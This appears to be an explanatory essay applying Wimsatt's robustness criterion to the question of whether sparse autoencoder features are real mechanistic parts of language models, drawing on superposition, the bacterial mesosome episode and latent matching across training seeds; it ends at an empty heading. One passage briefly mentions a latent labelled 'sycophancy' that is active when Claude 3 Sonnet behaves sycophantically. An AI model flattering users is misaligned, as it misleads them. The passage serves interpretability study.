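# Robustness as a test of whether sparse autoencoder features are real parts of a neural network

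## What are sparse autoencoder features, and what is a part of a mechanism?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained on the internal activity of another network, usually a language model. It rewrites each of that network's internal states as a sum of a few items, called features, from a very large set. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that looks for the mechanisms inside trained networks, examine the features one at a time, name many of them (for example, "Arabic script" or "Golden Gate Bridge"), and use them as parts of explanations of what the network does. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE with 16 million features for OpenAI's GPT-4.

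It is an open question whether SAE features are real pieces of the network or only a handy way of describing it. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic applied the method to a small language model. They left open whether models are "in some fundamental sense composed of features" or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. The philosopher William Wimsatt held that we may take something to be real when we can reach it in several independent ways, a property he called robustness. Before applying his test to SAEs, we need to be clear about what an SAE produces and what would make that product a part of a mechanism.

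### Neurons and superposition

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by weights set during training, adds constants and usually applies a simple nonlinear function. Each number that comes out is the value of one neuron. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one piece of input, which in a language model is a token (a word or a fragment of a word). We can treat these numbers as the coordinates of a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. This space is called activation space.

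Neurons are the obvious candidates for the parts of a network, and some have a clear role, such as the neurons in image classifiers that respond to curves. Many others, called polysemantic neurons, respond to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues mention one in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in their own small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It is hard to explain a network in terms of polysemantic neurons because we learn very little from knowing that one is active.

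*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes the superposition hypothesis, which is that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Because the features' directions are not exactly at right angles, the features interfere with each other, so when one is present, the others appear to be slightly present too. This interference seldom does much harm if most features are absent most of the time.

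Elhage and colleagues showed that this can happen by training very small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present all the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. They wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

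Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for superposition than they seem, because training can produce them without it. Bricken and colleagues show this with a network that has a single neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common features that never occur together. Each feature is followed by a different token. If the neuron turns on for only one feature, the network predicts that token perfectly and has to guess among three in the other cases, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it turns on for two features, the network always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favors the polysemantic neuron, although there is no superposition. To show that a network has hidden directions, researchers have to find the directions themselves.

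### How an SAE works

The search assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) calls a central conjecture of the field. In the form that SAE research commonly uses, the hypothesis is that every activation is approximately a constant plus a sum of directions, each multiplied by an amount that is zero or positive. If that holds and few of the amounts are above zero at once, finding the directions is a known mathematical problem called sparse dictionary learning. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) described this link at about the same time as Bricken and colleagues.

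An SAE is a cheap way of attacking that problem. It has two halves and a training objective:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here x is an activation from the network under study. The encoder subtracts a constant vector b, multiplies by a matrix E, adds another constant vector c, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result z, the code, is a list much longer than x, and most of its entries should be zero. The decoder multiplies the code by a matrix D and adds b back, which gives the reconstruction x̂. Each column of D is a decoder direction, a vector in activation space that researchers usually keep at length one.

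The loss has two terms. The reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The sparsity penalty λ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the entries of the code, multiplied by a number λ that the researcher picks. Raising λ gives codes with fewer active entries but a worse reconstruction. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, note that without the penalty an SAE could rebuild its inputs without disentangling anything, because its code has more than enough entries.

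A latent is one entry of the code, together with its row in the encoder and its column in the decoder. The decoder directions together form the dictionary, and the number of latents is its size. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. Researchers usually report sparsity as L0, the average number of latents active on an input.

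One reason Bricken and colleagues chose SAEs over stronger dictionary learning algorithms is that a stronger algorithm might find directions that the network has no way of using. Exact recovery of sparse codes is computationally very hard, and the network certainly doesn't do it. An SAE resembles a single layer of the network, so what it can extract should be closer to what the next layer could extract. This makes it plausible that the network can use the latents an SAE finds, but it doesn't guarantee that the network uses any particular one.

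Gao and colleagues replaced the sparsity penalty with a TopK encoder, which keeps the k largest entries of the code and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then the reconstruction error alone, and researchers can set the number of active latents directly instead of tuning λ. TopK also removes a known bias of the penalty, which pushes every active entry toward zero, including those that should be large. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), an SAE study of how language models reason, adopts TopK to avoid this bias. A drawback, which Bolik and colleagues point out, is that with k fixed, one latent can become active only if another becomes inactive.

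Both versions of the loss favor only accurate reconstruction from few latents, regardless of what the network does with the activation. Gao and colleagues note that an SAE with infinitely many latents, one active at a time, could have a separate latent for every possible activation. It would be perfectly accurate and as sparse as possible, but it would reveal no structure. A good score on the training objective is therefore not evidence that the latents are parts of a mechanism.

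### Three directions in a plane

A small case shows how much the sparsity requirement decides. Take a network with two neurons and three unit directions in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The vectors d₁, d₂ and d₃ sum to zero. Suppose the activation is 3·d₁, the point (3, 0). The code (3, 0, 0) reconstructs it exactly, and so does (4, 1, 1), since 4·d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = 4·d₁ − d₁ = 3·d₁. Adding the same positive amount to all three entries of a code never changes the reconstruction, so infinitely many codes reconstruct the activation with zero error.

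Only the sparsity requirement distinguishes the codes (3, 0, 0) and (4, 1, 1). Their entries sum to 3 and 6, so their penalties are 3λ and 6λ, and they have one and three active latents. The penalty also introduces the bias that TopK removes. With λ = 0.2, the code with the lowest loss is (2.9, 0, 0), because reducing the activation slightly lowers the penalty more than it raises the reconstruction error. TopK with k = 1 allows the full value of 3.

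*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three directions to stand for red, green and blue. A dark red with the code (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink with the code (1, 2/3, 2/3) land on the same point of the plane. If we allow at most two active colors, each point has only one code, but salmon and white become impossible because they need all three colors.

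The same is true of a network. If it held 4, 1 and 1 of three features, its activation would be identical to that of a network holding 3, 0 and 0, and an SAE would return the sparse answer. We could not detect the mistake from that activation. The sparse code is right only if the network's own features are sparse, which the method assumes and the SAE does not test.

The encoder adds an error of its own. For example, the activation 3·d₁ + d₂ has the sparse code (3, 1, 0). If the encoder's rows are the three directions themselves, without constants, its output before ReLU is 2.5, −0.5 and −2, so after ReLU only d₁ remains active, at 2.5. The encoder misses the weaker feature, d₂, although the dictionary contains exactly the right direction for it. Training can improve on this encoder, but one layer with a ReLU cannot recover every two-color code in the plane without error.

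In this example the directions were known in advance. A real SAE must also learn the directions from the activations, which may not determine a unique dictionary.

### Latents and features

The example also shows why the items in a dictionary need a different name from the things they are meant to represent. A latent is a component of the SAE, while a feature is what the latent is supposed to pick out in the network under study. Bolik and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, describing a feature as a concept the model actually operates on and a latent as a learned direction that may encode it. The glossary in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) also defines a latent as belonging to the SAE and not to the data. Many papers, including Bricken and colleagues', call the latent itself a feature, so readers can easily take "the SAE has a feature for X" to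 mean "the network has a feature for X".

A feature is harder to define. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first is any function of the input, but that includes arbitrary mixtures, so "cat plus car" would count as much as "cat". The second is any property that people can understand, but a network may well have learned something that nobody understands yet. They leaned toward the third, a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, but admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

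*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the confusion to a missed distinction. Philosophers of mind routinely distinguish a representation's vehicle, the internal state that does the representing, from its content, the thing it represents. On a fuel gauge, the vehicle is the needle's position and the content is the amount of fuel. Researchers sometimes use "feature" for a direction in activation space and sometimes for what that direction represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and evidence about one does not necessarily settle anything about the other.

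### Mechanisms and their parts

Williams and colleagues hold that interpretability researchers seek what philosophers of science call mechanistic explanation. The modern account comes from the new mechanists, who worked mainly from cases in biology and neuroscience. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, defined mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes", running from a starting condition to a finishing one. Their standard example is a chemical synapse. One neuron releases transmitter molecules, the molecules diffuse across a gap and bind to receptors, and the second neuron's voltage changes. The neurons, molecules and receptors are entities, and releasing, diffusing and binding are activities. The organization includes how close the two cells are and the order and speed of the steps.

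Other definitions differ in emphasis. In 2005, William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen defined a mechanism as a structure that performs a function because of its parts, their operations and how these fit together. Carl Craver's 2007 book supplied the now-standard picture, which shows the behavior of the whole system above and the parts inside it, with their activities, below. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition that most of the field can accept, in which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of entities whose activities and interactions, suitably organized, are responsible for that phenomenon.

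A part, or component, is then one of those entities. This makes parthood relative to a phenomenon, since what belongs to the mechanism depends on what contributes to the behavior we want to explain. Philosophers differ on what else a part requires. Some require that the interactions within a part be stronger than its interactions with its neighbors. Stuart Glennan required in 1996 that a part be real in its own right, so that one could in principle remove it and study it elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this may be too strict for the short-lived parts of some biochemical mechanisms. Craver has his own tests for telling real parts from invented ones.

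Bricken and colleagues' best-known example can stand in for the synapse. Given text in Arabic script, their one-layer language model predicts more Arabic script. Individual neurons explain little of this phenomenon. The neuron whose activity best matches a latent for Arabic script responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. The latent's decoder direction has sizeable weights on at least 27 neurons, and when the latent is active, Arabic characters become more probable as the next token. The latent looks like an entity whose activity helps produce the phenomenon. But when an SAE yields a latent for some concept, does the network contain a corresponding part? Whether something spread over that many neurons can be a part at all is a separate question.

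### Three claims about one latent

People who call a sparse autoencoder feature a real part of a network usually mean that its direction matters to the network, that its latent is a single unit of the network, and that its verbal label is right. Each of these claims can be true while the others are false.

The claim that the direction matters is causal, so the activations alone can't establish it. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that latents "could in theory represent structure in the training data alone", without any relevance to what the network does. To test this, they ran the model on a text up to the layer in question, subtracted the contribution of the Arabic latent, and let the model finish. Its predictions of Arabic tokens got worse, and almost all the tokens that became more likely were punctuation marks that other scripts share. The SAE was trained without using the model's outputs,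 so this was new information. But it doesn't show that the latent is a unit, because later layers that use the plane in the example above will react to a push along any direction in it, including directions that belong to no feature.

For the latent to be one unit of the network, it should correspond to one thing in the network. It is unclear whether the Arabic latent does. It stayed silent on several instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another latent for Arabic script was active in exactly those places. At least two more latents also respond to Arabic and related scripts. The network may have one Arabic feature that the SAE has split, several features, or something continuous with no natural borders. Counting units also requires a rule for when two latents are the same. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) lists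 four candidates: the decoder directions match, the latents are active on the same inputs, they have the same effect on the output, or they get the same description in words. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the first two can disagree completely, even when two SAEs both reconstruct perfectly. The SAEs can contain latents with identical directions that are never active together, or latents at right angles that are always active together. Researchers commonly check for unity by repeating the training from another random start to see whether the same latent returns, and the answer depends on which rule they apply.

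A label is a claim about what a latent represents. Researchers, or increasingly language models, write labels by reading the texts on which a latent is most active, or by listing the output words that its direction favors. A label based on the strongest examples may fit the weaker ones badly. Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the tokens in the training data and 81 percent of the tokens on which the Arabic latent is active, but that share is 98 percent where the latent is strongly active and only 25 percent where it is barely active. Labels can also be too broad and still score well. Gao and colleagues cite a case in which a unit was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an automatic rating method gave a high score to an explanation that covered every "stop". Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that such ratings are limited because a good description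 predicts when a latent will be active on new text, which leaves open what the latent does in the network.

A label can fit every example that activates a latent and still misdescribe what the latent represents. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses a latent in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that is labeled "sycophancy" and is active when the model is being sycophantic. A person can flatter without thinking about flattery, or even without having the concept, and the same may be true of a model. The latent might mark a way of answering without representing sycophancy. Its direction could still strongly affect the output, and the latent could still be a single unit.

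## What is Wimsatt's test for what is real?

A single SAE cannot settle any of these claims about a latent. To learn whether a latent matches something in the network, we need another way of reaching the same thing, and we need to know how strongly agreement between the two supports the match. Wimsatt (1994), in *The Ontology of Complex Systems*, calls a thing robust if we have access to it "in a variety of independent ways", where access can mean detecting, measuring, deriving, defining or producing it. We have good reason to think a robust thing is real, because otherwise we would have to be wrong in several unconnected ways at once.

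Wimsatt applies the test to properties, relations and propositions as well as objects. The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a narrower test. He held that we may believe in an entity if we can manipulate it in experiments by different means. Wimsatt also accepts other kinds of access, from observation that does not disturb the object to mathematical proof.

### Why the test is local and fallible

Foundationalists try to settle what exists once and for all by starting from things nobody can doubt and accepting only those and whatever follows from them. Wimsatt does not believe that any starting point is both beyond doubt and rich enough to lead to interesting conclusions. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, also objects to theories of science that suit only an imaginary being with perfect knowledge and unlimited power to calculate. Such theories do not help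 actual scientists, who have limited time and data.

Wimsatt wants the kind of standard scientists already apply to particular results. A biologist who sees an unfamiliar body in a stained cell asks whether the stain produced it, not what existence is. Her answer is local because it concerns one result and draws on what people know about one technique, and it may be wrong.

Wimsatt accepts this and classes robustness analysis as a heuristic. A heuristic takes much less effort than a method that is certain to work, but it sometimes gives wrong answers. These errors follow a pattern, so once we understand a heuristic we can describe the cases in which it will fail. Robustness analysis fails mainly when ways of accessing something look independent but are not.

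Wimsatt also argues that the test fits what we ordinarily mean by an object. An object has many properties, and we generally need different procedures to detect different properties, so anything we would call an object can be detected in several ways. A mirage fails the test because we can see it but not touch it. Galileo, Descartes and Locke made a similar distinction. They held that shape and size belong to objects themselves, since we can both see and feel them, while color and taste, which we each perceive through a single sense, are partly our own contribution.

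### The four steps

In the 1981 paper, Wimsatt describes robustness analysis as a procedure with four steps:

1. Study several independent ways of deriving, identifying or measuring something.
2. Look for what stays the same across their results.
3. Find out how far the agreement extends and what conditions it depends on.
4. Explain the cases in which the agreement fails.

Wimsatt's test involves explaining disagreements between methods as well as collecting agreements. A straight stick standing in water looks bent, but a hand running along it finds no bend. Looking at the stick from other angles and pulling it out shows that the apparent bend depends on the water, and refraction explains why. We then know more about the stick and the conditions in which sight misleads us.

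Wimsatt describes this double gain in the 1994 paper. Early in an investigation, researchers use the agreement between methods to infer that some object exists. Once they accept that it exists, they use the remaining differences between methods to learn about it and to calibrate the methods against each other.

### Robust theorems and robust things

Wimsatt took the idea from the population biologist Richard Levins, who used it to test the results of mathematical models rather than to decide what is real. The systems Levins studied were too complicated to describe faithfully, so every model of them contained false simplifications. In 1966 he proposed studying the same problem with several models that shared a biological assumption but differed in their simplifications. If they all gave a similar result, the result probably did not depend on any one simplification. He called such a result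 a robust theorem and summed up the method as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". One of his robust theorems is that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches.

Eronen (2015), in *Robustness and Reality*, separates Levins's method from Wimsatt's test, although Wimsatt tends to treat them as one idea. Levins's method yields a proposition that follows from several models, none of which detects or measures anything. Its critics complained that it seems to confirm a claim without any observation. Eronen notes that even its defenders agree it cannot justify belief in a real cause without empirical support. Wimsatt's test usually starts from observation, since the different ways of accessing a thing are mostly ways of detecting or measuring it.

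An SAE resembles an instrument because it works on activations that researchers have recorded from a network. It also resembles one of Levins's models, because it assumes that activations are sums of a few directions. When several SAEs agree, part of the agreement may come from that assumption.

### How much agreement is worth

Wimsatt supports the test with a calculation from reliability theory. If each step of an argument independently has a probability p₀ of being wrong, an argument that depends on m steps succeeds with probability (1 − p₀)ᵐ. With 20 steps and a 5 percent chance of error at each, that probability is only 0.36. But if m independent arguments lead to the same conclusion, and each has a probability p₀ of failing, the probability that they all fail is p₀ᵐ. Three such arguments that each fail 30 percent of the time will all fail only 2.7 percent of the time. Wimsatt concludes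 that a result with several independent derivations is more certain than the strongest of them.

To apply this to evidence, we also need to know how often a check confirms something real. Suppose we run three checks on whether a candidate is real, and beforehand we think it is as likely to be real as not. Each check confirms a real candidate 90 percent of the time and wrongly confirms a false one 30 percent of the time. The table gives the probability that the candidate is real if all three checks confirm it.

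| Checks | All confirm a real candidate | All confirm a false candidate | Probability that the candidate is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Three checks with independent errors | 0.729 | 0.027 | 0.96 |
| Three checks with a shared fault | 0.729 | 0.20 | 0.78 |

If errors are independent, all three checks confirm a false candidate with probability 0.3³ = 0.027, so the probability in the last column is 0.729/(0.729 + 0.027), or 0.96. In the bottom row, a common fault makes all three checks confirm a false candidate 20 percent of the time, and the rest of the time each check errs independently with probability 0.125. Each check's overall error rate is still 30 percent, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. But all three now err together with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³, or about 0.20, which lowers the probability in the last column to 0.78.

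With the shared fault, the second and third checks together raise the probability by only three percentage points. Passing a fourth check with the same fault would lower it slightly, to 0.77, because a real candidate sometimes fails a check, while the fault makes a false candidate pass every time. The gap between independent checks and checks with a shared fault is larger when the candidate is less likely to be real at the start. If only one candidate in ten is real, three independent checks bring the probability to 0.75, while three checks with the shared fault bring it to 0.29.

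To find the fault, we would have to look at how often the checks go wrong together. Testing each check separately would not reveal it, since each has the same error rate as before.

The errors of the two methods need to be independent. Their results will always be correlated if the methods are good and there is something for them to detect. Eronen's example is a mercury thermometer and a radiation thermometer, which agree because they measure the same temperature, but rely on different physical principles and so are unlikely to fail for the same reason. Wimsatt warns that physically different methods do not always have independent errors, so the independence of their errors is a further hypothesis.

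### Agreement without independence

Wimsatt calls agreement between methods that only seem independent "pseudo-robustness." For example, newer IQ tests agree with older ones, but the makers of the newer tests picked questions partly for that agreement.

His main case is group selection, the idea that evolution can favor a trait because groups that have it do better than other groups. By the late 1970s biologists had built many mathematical models of it, and nearly all of them implied that it would matter only under conditions that rarely occur in nature. Michael Wade then tested group selection on laboratory populations of flour beetles. He found that group selection could overpower opposing selection between individuals under a wide range of conditions.

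Wade reexamined twelve of the models. Most of their simplifying assumptions differed, as Levins's method requires, but five recurred. Every model made at least three of them, and five models made all five. All five assumptions were biologically unrealistic, and each on its own made group selection look weaker. One was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they reproduce, which leaves out the more powerful source of selection. Another was that a single gene controls the trait, whereas Wade's experiments showed selection acting on traits that depend on several genes.

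Some of the modelers were sympathetic to group selection and others were skeptical, but these differences did not keep them from making the same error. Wimsatt traces the error to a habit of thinking of a group as a collection of individuals instead of as a unit with its own ways of reproducing and varying.

### The mesosome

Wimsatt calls the bacterial mesosome a more challenging case. In the 1950s biologists learned to see the inside of bacteria with the electron microscope by treating the cells with a chemical fixative, often osmium tetroxide, embedding them, and cutting them into extremely thin slices. Nanninga (2023) recalls in *Molecular Cytology of ‘Little Animals’* that Chapman and Hillier described "peripheral bodies" in the cells in 1953. In 1960 Fitz-James saw a membrane body in the middle of *Bacillus megaterium* and named it the mesosome. Woutera van Iterson, who ran the electron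 microscopy laboratory in Amsterdam, thought these bodies were the bacterial counterpart of mitochondria, which supply energy in animal and plant cells.

Biologists also proposed that the mesosome had a role in cell division. In slices of *Bacillus subtilis* it seemed to touch the nucleoid, the region that holds the cell's DNA. Antoinette Ryter's work led to a model in which mesosomes attach the DNA to the cell membrane and then divide in two, so that the two copies of the DNA can separate. By the late 1960s, several laboratories had pictures of mesosomes.

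Nanninga, who worked in van Iterson's laboratory, began to study *Bacillus subtilis* by freeze-fracturing around 1967. This technique involves freezing living cells, breaking them open in a vacuum and making a metal replica of the broken surface, so the cells need no chemical fixation. He eventually concluded that cells prepared this way had no mesosomes. If he treated the cells with osmium tetroxide before freezing them, mesosomes appeared. Since the fixative was the only difference, it was the likely cause. When he presented this at conferences, he met disbelief and sometimes open hostility. In his 1971 paper he recommended only "some care" in drawing conclusions from chemically fixed material, which he now describes as a softened version of his real opinion.

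Other researchers then varied the preparation systematically. According to Wimsatt, the size and number of mesosomes changed with the preparation method in ways that made no sense for a part of a cell. By the mid-1980s biologists had what he calls a virtual recipe book for producing or avoiding them. They could also explain how mesosomes form. Preparation makes the nucleoid contract, and its connections to the cell membrane pull folds of membrane inward. The folds are more likely if the membrane is damaged and less likely if the connections are broken.

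The folds are real membrane, and they still turn up. *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont* reports that mesosome-like structures frequently appeared in *Bacillus subtilis* treated with a toxic compound, and notes that antibiotics often have the same effect. The mistake was to take the folds for an organelle of healthy cells.

### What the mesosome implies for the test

The historian Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that the mesosome case counts against robustness as a test of what is real. *Defending Robustness* (Culp 1994) summarizes his argument before replying to it. For 15 years, microscopists treated images made with a variety of preparation techniques as evidence for mesosomes, and then they decided that the techniques had produced the mesosomes. Agreement between techniques had therefore not shown what was real. Rasmussen also thought the microscopists' reasoning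 was circular, a problem the sociologist Harry Collins calls the experimenter's regress. Scientists trust an experiment because it gives the right result, but they can only learn the right result by experiment.

Culp replied that a fuller reading of the literature shows that the test worked. She pointed out that support for the mesosome as a natural structure stopped growing, while robust evidence that it was an artifact kept accumulating. In the end, she argued, the more robust body of data went against the mesosome, and microscopists were right to rely on it. Wimsatt reports her argument and agrees with it.

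Rasmussen and Culp are each right about part of the episode. Rasmussen's objection holds if the test only counts agreeing techniques, because someone who did that in 1965 would have accepted the mesosome. The techniques differed in detail, but those that used a chemical fixative shared a step that could fold the membrane, like the common fault in the example above. Culp's reply holds for Wimsatt's whole procedure, which did give the right answer. Biologists exposed the error by asking what conditions the agreement depended on and explaining why it failed, though this took a long time.

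The regress is also weaker than it looks, because biologists could assess freezing without referring to mesosomes. Nanninga mentions that frozen yeast cells could continue to grow after thawing, which suggests that freezing does them little harm.

Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, offers a different account, in which microbiologists reached their verdict by what he calls reliable process reasoning. On his account, they worked out which way of preparing cells was reliable and believed what it showed, and agreement with other methods had little to do with it. Later practice gives him some support. According to *Loose Morphology and High Dynamism of OSER Structures*, an electron microscopy study of plant cell membranes, researchers regard freezing as the most reliable way of fixing cells to study their fine structure.

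Hudson extended the argument in his 2014 book *Seeing Things*, which Jacob Stegenga reviewed in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. Hudson holds that a scientist who has used the most reliable method available can ignore less reliable ones, and that nobody has given a clear account of the independence that robustness requires.

Stegenga answers with a medical example. Suppose that one small randomized trial finds that a drug lowers the risk of death by 2 percent, while ten large studies of a kind that many people trust less find that it raises the risk by 1 percent. A doctor should not disregard the ten studies, because they still provide evidence, even if it is less reliable. His point is strongest where methods differ moderately in reliability, which he thinks is the usual situation in science.

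Hudson and Stegenga also disagree about why a second witness adds evidence. Elliott Sober had argued that two independent and minimally reliable witnesses who agree give stronger evidence than either does alone. Hudson objected that, by the same reasoning, one witness who repeats himself should also add evidence. Stegenga shows that this does not follow. Once a witness has made a statement, the probability that he made it is 1, so hearing it again changes nothing. A different witness might have said something else, so his agreement is informative. Likewise, repeating an identical check on identical data adds no evidence.

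### Conflicting and worthless checks

Stegenga himself criticizes robustness. In a 2009 paper, which Eronen discusses, he pointed out that evidence in real cases often conflicts, and that a test based on agreement offers little guidance when methods disagree. It is also hard to decide how much weight each kind of evidence deserves.

The three checks in the table show how much a disagreement matters. Suppose that their errors are independent, and that two checks confirm the candidate and one does not. The probability that it is real is then 0.081/(0.081 + 0.063), or 0.56, compared with 0.96 for three confirmations and 0.75 for a single check. If the check that does not confirm the candidate is one that confirms 99 percent of real things, the probability falls to 0.11. So a majority of methods can be wrong, as it was with the mesosome, and we cannot tell whether it is without knowing how reliable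 each method is. Hudson is right on this point, but we do not have to ignore the weaker methods, since they still enter the calculation.

According to Eronen, Brett Calcott objected that adding more methods does not increase our justification if each has less than an even chance of being correct. Wimsatt's formula does not show this, because p₀ᵐ shrinks as checks are added whenever p₀ is below 1. Suppose each check confirms 50 percent of false candidates and 40 percent of real ones. Three independent checks will all confirm a false candidate 12.5 percent of the time and a real one 6.4 percent of the time, so three confirmations should lower our confidence that a candidate is real from 0.5 to 0.34. Agreement counts in a candidate's favor only if the checks confirm real things more often than false ones, and to know whether they do, we need some cases where we already know the answer.

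### Justification by degrees

Eronen accepts that such problems need more work, but does not think they refute the test. Some things are more robust than others, and a thing can become more robust as scientists invent new methods, but most philosophers would not say that some things are more real than others, or that a thing can become more real in this way. Wimsatt has accepted that his criterion commits him to degrees of reality. Eronen instead takes robustness to be a source of justification for our beliefs. On his definition, a thing is robust for a scientific community at a certain time to the extent that its members can detect, measure, derive or produce it, or use it in explanations, in a variety of independent ways. The more robust it is, the more they are justified in believing that it is real.

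No single kind of access is necessary. Nobody can produce a supernova, for example, but astronomers can detect and measure one in many ways. Eronen drops "definable" from Wimsatt's list, because having several definitions of a gene does not give us better reason to believe in genes. He suggests that independent methods should rely partly on different theoretical assumptions, physical processes or experimental setups, and should not share any doubtful or unconfirmed assumption. He admits that nobody has a fully satisfactory account of independence.

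On Eronen's view, robustness is also not the only source of justification, so a thing that lacks it may still be real. In the late 1960s, the neuroscientists Horace Barlow and William Levick recorded from hundreds of cells in the retinas of cats and found three unusual ones. These cells responded slowly, and their activity rose steadily with the brightness of the light. Barlow and Levick called them luminance units but wrote that it was "obviously risky" to treat them as a distinct category. No other method had detected them and no theory accounted for them. Decades later, a separate line of research found rare retinal cells that contain their own light-sensitive pigment and respond even when the rods and cones are blocked. They make up 1 to 3 percent of the cells of their type and respond in the same slow and steady way. Researchers can now study them by staining, electrical recording and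 knocking out genes. The luminance units were very probably these cells, so they were real even though nobody in 1969 had good grounds for saying so.

A method that relies on agreement can remove something real. Wimsatt describes how scientists combined many satellite pictures of Mars to get rid of random noise. Features that stayed in the same place grew clearer with each added picture. The moon Deimos was in a different place each time, so the procedure erased it along with the noise. The scientists knew that Deimos was there and could recover it by adjusting the program. If they had not known, its absence from the final image would not have been evidence about whether it existed.

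### Real parts

Wimsatt's test applies to anything that might be real, whereas the question about SAE features is whether they are parts of a mechanism. Carl Craver's 2007 book *Explaining the Brain* makes robustness one of four tests for telling real parts from invented ones. A real part has a stable set of properties. It is robust, meaning that researchers can detect it with techniques that are causally and theoretically independent of each other. They can use it to change other parts or the behavior of the whole. It is also physiologically plausible, meaning that it does not exist only in contrived laboratory conditions or in damaged tissue.

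The mesosome fails more than one of these tests. Its properties were not stable, because its size and number depended on how the cells were prepared. It also seems to occur only in cells that a fixative or a toxin has disturbed. Biologists could produce it at will, but that is not enough to show that it is real.

These tests carry over to neural networks with some adjustment. In place of physiological conditions, a network has ordinary operating conditions, which are the kinds of input it usually processes and the strengths its activations usually reach. If a latent's direction affects a model's output only when researchers push the activation along it much further than any normal text does, the effect is real and reproducible, but it does not show that the latent is part of the mechanism the model uses on normal text.

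## Do the same features return when training is repeated?

The simplest way to test a latent is to train the SAE again with a different seed, the number that determines the random starting weights. If everything else stays the same, a latent that matches something in the network should return, while one that depends on the starting weights should not.

Wimsatt's test requires independent ways of detecting a thing, and two runs that differ only in their seed are barely independent. They share the network, the text, the loss and the number of latents, and any of these could lead both runs to the same mistake. If a latent returns, we can rule out only the starting weights as its source. If it doesn't, it may have been an accident of one run, or the two runs may have divided the same thing in different ways.

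### Matching two dictionaries

The latents of an SAE have no natural order. If we shuffle them, moving each latent's encoder row and decoder column together, the SAE still computes the same function. Latent 500 in one run has no special connection to latent 500 in another, so researchers pair latents by comparing their directions. They use cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For vectors of length one, it equals the dot product.

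Researchers commonly pair the latents of two dictionaries in one of two ways. Nearest-neighbor matching pairs each latent in one dictionary with the most similar latent in the other, even if several latents get the same partner. One-to-one matching uses the Hungarian algorithm to give each latent its own partner while maximizing the total similarity. Suppose dictionary A has directions at 0 and 30 degrees in a plane, and dictionary B has directions at 10 and 100 degrees. Both directions in A are closest to B's 10-degree direction, with similarities of 0.98 and 0.94, so nearest-neighbor matching pairs both with it. One-to-one matching has to pair A's 30-degree direction with B's 100-degree direction, with a similarity of only 0.34.

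Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that both methods give essentially the same share of matching latents on real dictionaries.

Most researchers count two latents as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to 46 degrees. This criterion is much stricter in a space with many dimensions than in a plane. In a plane, four directions at right angles would match every possible direction, because no direction is more than 45 degrees from the nearest of the four. GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has activations of 768 numbers. The similarities between random unit vectors of that size average zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√768, or about 0.036. A similarity of 0.7 is more than 19 standard deviations from the average, so a match is not a coincidence between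 random vectors. The best of 16,384 random candidates would typically reach only about 0.14.

Activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and an SAE needs latents in the directions with the most variation to reconstruct the activations. Two dictionaries fitted to the same activations could therefore resemble each other even if the network did not use any of their directions as a unit. A better baseline than random vectors is the agreement between SAEs fitted to the activations of an untrained network.

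### Latents that do not return

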